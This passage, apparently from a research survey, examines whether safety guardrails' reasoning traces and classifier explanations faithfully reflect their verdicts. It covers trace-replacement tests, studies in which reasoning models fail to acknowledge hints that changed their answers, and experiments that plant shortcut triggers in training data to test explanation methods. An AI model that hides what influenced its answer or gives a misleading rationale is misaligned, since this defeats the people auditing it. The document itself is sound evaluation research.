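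A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

- In its ordinary response, the reasoning and the answer took the same position, or the model explained why it had changed its mind.
- The same was true of its response after the insertion.
- The insertion changed the position of either its own reasoning or its answer.

By this definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The best model, Qwen3-32B, met all three conditions on 73.3% of problems, while gpt-oss-120b did so on 27.5%. The average across models was 70.2% for legal decisions but 24.2% for code. After training on worked examples, reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% for one model and from 61.4% to 50.9% for another. Rewarding guardrails for correct verdicts could also make their reasoning less faithful.

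Most of the failures behind the 49.7% were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as when a model accepted the flawed argument in its reasoning but silently corrected it in its answer, so the figure doesn't mean that half the reasoning had no effect. Under the published definition, a model also fails if it openly points out the planted mistake and keeps its original position, although we would want a guardrail to do that. Anyone who adapts this test should report the three conditions separately and count open corrections as their own category.

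To test a guardrail, the evaluator could replace "The post insults other users" in its reasoning trace with "The post thanks another user" and let the guardrail finish. The evaluator should also delete any sentence that states the verdict, because otherwise the guardrail may copy it. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is a useful control because it shouldn't change the verdict. The test is hard to run on some commercial models, which block changes to their reasoning. When Han, Lee and Do put a flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

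### Three invented guardrails with the same trace

Consider three guardrails that flag "You idiots ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp" and write "The post insults other users" before the verdict:

- **Verdict first:** the signature determines the verdict, and the trace has no effect on it.
- **Steered trace:** the signature causes the guardrail to write about insults, and the verdict follows the trace.
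- **Sound trace:** the insult causes the guardrail to write about insults, and the verdict follows the trace.

| Test | Verdict first | Steered trace | Sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a copy without reasoning | Probably as accurate | Probably as accurate | Probably as accurate |
| Resample the trace | Still toxic | Still toxic | Still toxic |
| Probe the state before the trace | Verdict readable | Verdict probably readable | Verdict probably readable |
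| Replace the trace with one about thanks | Still toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Remove the signature and run the guardrail again | Not toxic | Not toxic | Still toxic |

Of the four reasoning tests, only replacing the trace separates Verdict first from Sound trace and Steered trace. Both of those pass, even though Steered trace's written reason leaves out the signature. A trace can determine the verdict and still misstate what set the process off, and the evaluator has to change the post to detect this.

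A trace can also be true without affecting the verdict. Suppose a guardrail reacted only to insults, and reached its verdict before generating a trace that said the post insults other users. Replacing the trace wouldn't change the verdict, but the original trace would still be correct about what determined it. So even if Na is right that guardrails usually reach a verdict before they reason, their traces aren't necessarily unfaithful.

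### Agreement between the policy, the rationale and the verdict

Wang and colleagues also used a teacher model that was given the correct label to write the rationales for training ConsisGuard. They kept only the rationales that a judging model scored highly for applying the safety policy and supporting the verdict. For the larger version of ConsisGuard, the average consistency score on prompts rose from 8.02 out of 10 before training to 9.39, and F1 rose from 69.94 to 81.58. They found that examples with lower consistency had lower F1, so the score may help identify verdicts that need review.

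Higher consistency doesn't always bring higher accuracy. A version trained with a standard preference-learning method scored higher than ConsisGuard for consistency on prompts in the same experiment (9.65 vs. 9.36), but its F1 was about a point lower.

Agreement between the rationale and the verdict also doesn't show that the rationale caused the verdict. The guardrail may generate the rationale to fit a verdict it has already reached, or both may depend separately on the prompt, so all three hypothetical guardrails would get high scores.

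Wang and colleagues accept that consistent training examples don't guarantee an internal link between rationale and verdict. They add a training stage that targets the parts of the model involved in each, which may strengthen that link. Swapping in a different rationale and checking whether the verdict changes would test this more directly.

### How often reasoning models disclose an influence

Recent measurements outside moderation give some idea of how much a trace can leave out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on them in 41,832 runs. Like the earlier experiments with biased contexts, the study checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied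 by type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Many reasoning models produce a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user, and the two can disclose different things. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same data in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and found that they diverged in 55.4%. Some models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint, so this figure isn't a precise estimate of how often they concealed its influence.

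DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in Young's study, but its reasoning and final text diverged in 92.5% of cases. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, and its two texts diverged in only 32.6% of cases. Low divergence can therefore mean that neither text mentions the hint. If a platform shows moderators only a guardrail's final justification, the evaluator should check that text separately, because it may omit an influence that the longer reasoning mentions.

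### What a trace can do for an auditor

Na acknowledges that people can audit a written rationale and that this has value even if the rationale didn't change the verdict. This is right in one respect, because an auditor can treat the rationale as an argument about the post and check it against the post and the rules. A rationale that points out a coded threat may save the auditor time, whether or not the guardrail relied on the threat.

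Liu and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind of benefit. They had three annotators review GuardReasoner's apparent errors alongside its verdicts and explanations. After the annotators corrected the labels, the largest model's F1 for harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. But they reviewed only cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, so every correction favoured GuardReasoner. There was also no comparison group without explanations. Some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but GuardReasoner's explanations could also have persuaded the annotators to accept its mistakes.

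If auditors need only an argument for a verdict, the guardrail doesn't have to write one for every input. Na suggests using a fast label-only model and adding a rationale when someone requests an audit. LR-GUARD, the guardrail in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, already works in a similar way. Its reconstructed traces were close in meaning to those of ARBITER, its teacher model, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, but this doesn't show that either model's traces give the real basis for its verdicts.

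The reply fails when the auditor wants to know how the guardrail reached its decision, for example to check whether it treats app users unfairly. All three invented guardrails would produce the same sentence about insults. To find the fault, the auditor needs to be able to run the guardrail again without the signature, which is impossible if the platform provides only the traces.

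## Trying the methods on classifiers with a planted shortcut

The forum classifiers are easy to check because we have their formulas. Nobody has such a formula for a real guardrail, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, and these can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes criteria that rank the same explanations differently. The criteria differ in what they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results.

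Highlighting methods disagree as well. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence from a film review that BERT classified. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, and another ranked it as the least important. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to react to actors' names would not know which method to believe.

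Researchers can find out which explanation methods to trust by trying them on a classifier when they already know what it relies on. They create such a classifier by planting a shortcut in its training data.

### Steps of the test

For the forum, the test would go like this:

1. Take training posts without the signature, and add "Sent via ForumApp" to some of the toxic ones.
2. Train a classifier on these posts. Then add the signature to new posts and check that it changes the verdict.
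3. Train a second classifier of the same design on the original posts, and check that the signature doesn't change its verdicts.
4. Run the method on both classifiers and see whether it tells them apart.

The second step is necessary because a classifier might not learn a correlation that is in its training data. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. An evaluator can therefore encourage the classifier to rely on the signature by making it predict the label more reliably than the insults do, but still has to confirm that the classifier relies on it.

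The clean classifier is also needed to catch methods that mark the signature whether or not it affects the classification. For example, a method that always highlights the last three words of a post would find the signature every time when tested on the contaminated classifier and look perfect.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The same design can be used with text classifiers, though the results may not carry over.

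To confirm that a model relies on the signal, they calculate a spurious score. They add the signal to images that don't contain it and that the model doesn't already assign to the signal's class. The score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to that class. They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class.

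For the forum classifiers, the evaluator would take posts that have no signature and that the classifier doesn't flag, then add the signature. Suppose 5% of the posts that Both leaves unflagged contain an insult:

| Classifier | Unflagged posts without the signature | Flagged after adding the signature | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | Those without an insult | None | 0 |
| Mostly signature | All | All | 1 |
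| Either | Those without an insult | All | 1 |
| Both | All | The 5% with an insult | 0.05 |

The classifier Both appears normal, although the signature determines its verdict on every insulting post. If the evaluator then used Both as the clean control, a method that correctly reported the signature would seem to raise a false alarm.

The score also depends on the sample. If half the posts contained an insult, the classifier Both would score 0.5 and count as neither spurious nor normal. As with counterfactual pairs, the evaluator can fix this by scoring insulting and harmless posts separately, which gives Both a score of 1 on the insulting posts and 0 on the harmless ones. More generally, the evaluator should split the sample by any feature that might have to be present for the shortcut to work.

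Some shortcuts make harmful content look safe, as refusal language does for several guardrails. In that case, the evaluator should start with harmful replies that the guardrail flags, add a refusal to each, and count how many it then labels safe.

### Detection, cause for concern and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues compare explanations from the spurious and normal models in three ways:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between the spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal and the correct explanation, which marks only the signal. High values are good.
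- The cause-for-concern measure is the similarity between the two models' explanations of images without the signal. If it is high, someone who looks only at such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- The false-alarm measure is the similarity between the two models' explanations of images with the signal. If it is high, the normal model may appear to rely on the signal too.

For highlighted images, they measure similarity with an index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for four highlighting methods on the hand X-rays:

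| Method | Detection, hospital tag | Detection, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They located the tag fairly well but failed on the blur. Guided Backpropagation was best at detecting the tag but also had the highest false-alarm score. A team that compared the methods only on the contaminated model would have chosen the one most likely to raise a false alarm on a sound model.

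The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods have values below 0.4, so the two models' highlights differed noticeably even without the tag. But a developer normally has no second model to compare with. Two normal models trained from different starting weights might also give different highlights, and comparing such a pair would show how much difference to expect.

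Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with examples, such as images with hospital tags. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than highlighting, but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for the spurious and normal models didn't differ significantly.

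The last kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When a spurious model classified an image with the signal, more of the listed images also contained the signal, so someone who knew what to look for could see the problem. But more of the listed images also belonged to the correct class. Researchers sometimes treat that as a sign of a good explanation, so here they would have had more confidence in a worse model.

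### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and didn't warn the other. These are the median answers:

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
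|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the median from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may have raised some doubts. With a warning, only concept activation brought the median below 3.

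One-point differences in this table call for caution. People who were warned but saw no explanation gave the spurious model a higher median than the normal one, for no obvious reason except chance. Still, even people who had been warned didn't reject the model after seeing highlights that marked the tag when it was present, so a method can pass an automated comparison without helping the people who have to use it.

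### Planted words in a toxicity classifier

Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test on text, and one of their three datasets consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The other two are collections of film reviews. They invented words that appear nowhere in the original data and planted them in three ways:

- One word determines the label by itself.
- One word determines the label, but only if a second word is also present.
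- Two words determine the label by their order.

In a blog post also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the third kind with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" but without "onea", the review keeps its original positive label.

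The researchers made each dataset 20% larger by adding examples with the shortcut. They then tested the classifiers on texts whose labels depended entirely on the planted words. The contaminated classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut. The clean ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary test data, the contaminated classifiers were on average no more than 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones, so the shortcut would have been hard to detect with a normal accuracy test.

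Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the planted words each highlighting method ranked at the top. For a two-word shortcut, precision is the share of the two top-ranked words that belong to it. These are the results on the toxicity data, using one of the better settings for each method:

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
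|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient length, which the paper calls the L2 norm, measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. It was almost perfect for BERT but the worst of the four methods for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. A team that chose its highlighting method based on results from another kind of model could therefore choose badly.

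Small implementation details also affected the results. When the researchers averaged the gradient's components instead of taking its length, precision for BERT on the toxicity data fell from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Changing the neutral starting point for Integrated Gradients moved the result on the ordered pair from 0.47 to 0.18. Readers therefore can't judge a paper's highlights if it reports only that it used "gradients" or "Integrated Gradients".

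Testing a method on one easy shortcut isn't enough. In BERT, LIME found the single planted word every time, but only 59% of the planted words when the shortcut needed a second word. The invented classifier Both has a two-word shortcut like this. A precision of about 0.5 on such a shortcut often means that the method found one word and missed the other. Gradient length had a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM on the word-in-context shortcut, but a reader would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both planted words.

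The precision scores cover only classifiers that had learned the shortcut. A method that highlights unusual words for some other reason would also have scored well, so the evaluation should include a false-alarm test like Adebayo and colleagues'. Gradient length gives every word a positive score, so it could show that the signature affects a forum classifier's output, but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted toxicity. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

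### Rarer and more realistic shortcuts

Invented words that always predict the label are an extreme kind of shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted the names of real actors in film reviews and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

When the names appeared in 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. With names in 1% of reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. Even when the names were rarer and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. A forum's staff could therefore create a shortcut with a few dozen badly chosen posts, and an evaluator can plant one without changing much of the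 data.

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked for false alarms when they compared highlighting methods. They scored each review once with the planted name and once with a random name, then measured how well the scores separated the two. LIME did about as well as their own method, which traces the verdict through the parts of the network that react most strongly, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. Their method produced a larger gap between the two sets of scores, so it would be easier to use without knowing the right cut-off. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000, but it requires access to the model's internals.

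Eshuijs and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by switching off the parts of the network that their method had identified. This reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, so the names had affected the classifier's predictions mostly through those parts. They caution that the method may mislead when a model uses context properly, because information about the label may then collect at the last word or punctuation mark.

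### Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

The same idea can test the metrics that score explanations, as well as the methods that produce them. The evaluator, knowing what a model relies on, writes one faithful and one unfaithful explanation of its verdict and checks which one the metric scores higher. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score.

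Two forum classifiers are enough for a small example. For the post with both the insult and the signature, "idiots" is the faithful highlight for Insult only, and "Sent via ForumApp" is the more faithful one for Mostly signature:

| Metric | Insult only: "idiots" | Insult only: signature | Mostly signature: "idiots" | Mostly signature: signature | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.905 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.833 | 1 |
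| Token F1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Token F1 scores "idiots" higher both times, so it is right once and wrong once, which is no better than chance. Human ratings would probably do the same.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, applied this test to written explanations. They changed which facts a language model treated as true, rather than planting a shortcut. One version might treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first. In the main experiments, they made these changes by putting the false facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves so that each pair differed as the test required.

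They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Five of the metrics apply to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with an ellipsis, adding mistakes and paraphrasing rewrite it, and CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer. The other two metrics in the table apply to explanations written afterwards. These are the results for fact-checking and for counting objects of a given type:

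| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
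| Counterfactual edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It was significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but its highest score was only 0.609. Filler tokens did well on fact-checking with Qwen and badly with Gemma. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance. The four metrics tested on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, didn't consistently do better there.

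CC-SHAP got the study's highest score, 0.939, with Gemma on an analogy task. That score is one of the least trustworthy, because the edits often seem to have failed on this task. After a successful edit, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, but this happened less than half the time. The researchers no longer knew which explanation was faithful, so scores on this task mean little.

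Simulatability and counterfactual edits scored near zero mostly because of ties, not because they systematically rated the wrong explanation higher. Their results for each example were coarse, so the two explanations usually tied, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler-token metric into a yes-or-no test, its score for fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. This supports the earlier objection that yes-or-no tests ignore the size of an effect.

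The zeros for counterfactual edits are also weak evidence about a targeted test, because Zaman and Srivastava inserted random adjectives and adverbs, which will seldom change an answer. Adding a suspected signature to a forum post is a much better test, because the evaluator has a reason to expect an effect.

The weak results for changing the reasoning are more worrying for anyone who evaluates guardrail traces, though we would partly expect them. A model may follow whichever explanation the researchers give it, even one that contradicts the fact they edited. Its answer then depends on the text even though the text doesn't name the right cause, as with the invented guardrail Steered trace.

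*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests several metrics without planting a shortcut, using two models that an outside criterion had already ranked. Every metric's scores differed significantly between the models, but one metric ranked them in the wrong order. A metric has to give a clean model a better score than a spurious one, so a significant difference between their scores isn't enough.

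*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with people's judgments of reasoning traces. About 69% of the traces that annotators called unfaithful had led to a wrong answer. Annotators can recognise a wrong answer without knowing how the model reached it, so their labels may partly reflect whether the answer was right. A planted shortcut avoids this problem because the researchers know the cause, having built it into the model.

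### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew what the shortcut was. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that highlighting can confirm a visible shortcut only if someone inspects the highlighting on an input that contains the shortcut, for the class the shortcut predicts. Someone who doesn't suspect the signature may never check a post that contains it. If 2% of the forum's posts carry the signature, a random sample of 30 posts has about a 55% chance of containing none.

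The posts without the signature would look reassuring. Mostly signature gives "You idiots ruined this thread." a probability of 0.119, and only the insult raises it above the minimum. Highlighting "idiots" is therefore completely faithful for that post, but the explanation can't show how the classifier uses a feature the post doesn't contain.

Looking at a few more explanations may not help much. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) starts from a positive review in which the word "memorable" had a high importance score of 0.48. Words more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high only 3.1% of the time, though a reader would naturally expect them to do so. More than a third of common words like "for" had scores that weren't negligible, though such words had seemed not to matter. Anyone who draws a general rule from a few highlights should test it on the rest of the data.

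Filippova and Ebert suggest adding up importance scores across many texts so that repeated patterns stand out. On the forum, "ForumApp" would have the highest total if the highlights were faithful, but adding up scores would not correct a mistake that the highlights repeat across texts.

Another approach is to search the training data first. For comment classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read examples without their labels and write possible patterns as short computer rules. They kept only the rules that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and ran their editing test on those. The rules covered six of the eight identity groups marked in the dataset, but not men or women. A simpler search for individual words that predict toxicity found only insults.

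They also checked for false alarms. On film reviews, none of the 13 word patterns they could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions once the edits preserved the review's meaning. This is encouraging, but because no shortcuts were planted in the comment data, we can't tell whether the search missed one involving men or women or there was none to find. The search also can't find features that are hard to write as rules, such as topic, style and probably many features of dialect.

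Planting shortcuts in classifiers would let researchers estimate how often a search misses one. One team could train 20 classifiers, each with a different shortcut, and another could search them without knowing what was planted. If the second team found 14 of the shortcuts, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, though with only 20 classifiers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The second team should also search some classifiers with no planted shortcut, because a search that reports a shortcut in every model isn't useful.

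### The missing test on guardrails

The toxicity experiment by Bastings and colleagues comes closest to a planted-shortcut test of a moderation system's explanations. There seems to be no such published test on a guardrail model, or on any moderation model that writes out its reasons. The existing results cover only word highlights from BERT and an LSTM, so we don't know how well the methods would work on a guardrail's reasoning trace.

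A planted-shortcut test wouldn't be difficult to run on a guardrail with open weights and public training data. Researchers could add the signature to some of the harmful training examples but leave it out of the written reasons, as a teacher model probably would. They would then train a contaminated guardrail and a clean one, and measure the spurious score separately on harmless and insulting posts.

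The most useful contaminated guardrail would flag harmless posts with the signature but give the same sensible reason as the clean one for flagging insulting posts. Researchers could give evaluators both guardrails, unlabeled, and ask them to find the faulty one using ratings, overlap scores, deletion tests or changes to the trace. If the evaluators never saw harmless posts with the signature, the test would show whether a method could expose the fault before it caused an obvious mistake. Only some evaluators should be told about the signature, since knowing about it made a difference in the study of 200 people.

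It would also be worth planting a shortcut in the prompt's style, such as by labeling every question safe, because a style is harder to remove in a deletion test than a signature. Adebayo and colleagues cite studies in which researchers deliberately made explanations misleading, so a developer who might benefit from a good result shouldn't be the only one to run the test.

An outside auditor can't retrain a commercial guardrail, so they would have to rely on tests of similar models. It is uncertain how similar the models need to be. Gradient length found 99% of the single planted words in BERT but 37% in the LSTM, although both had learned the same shortcut from the same comments.
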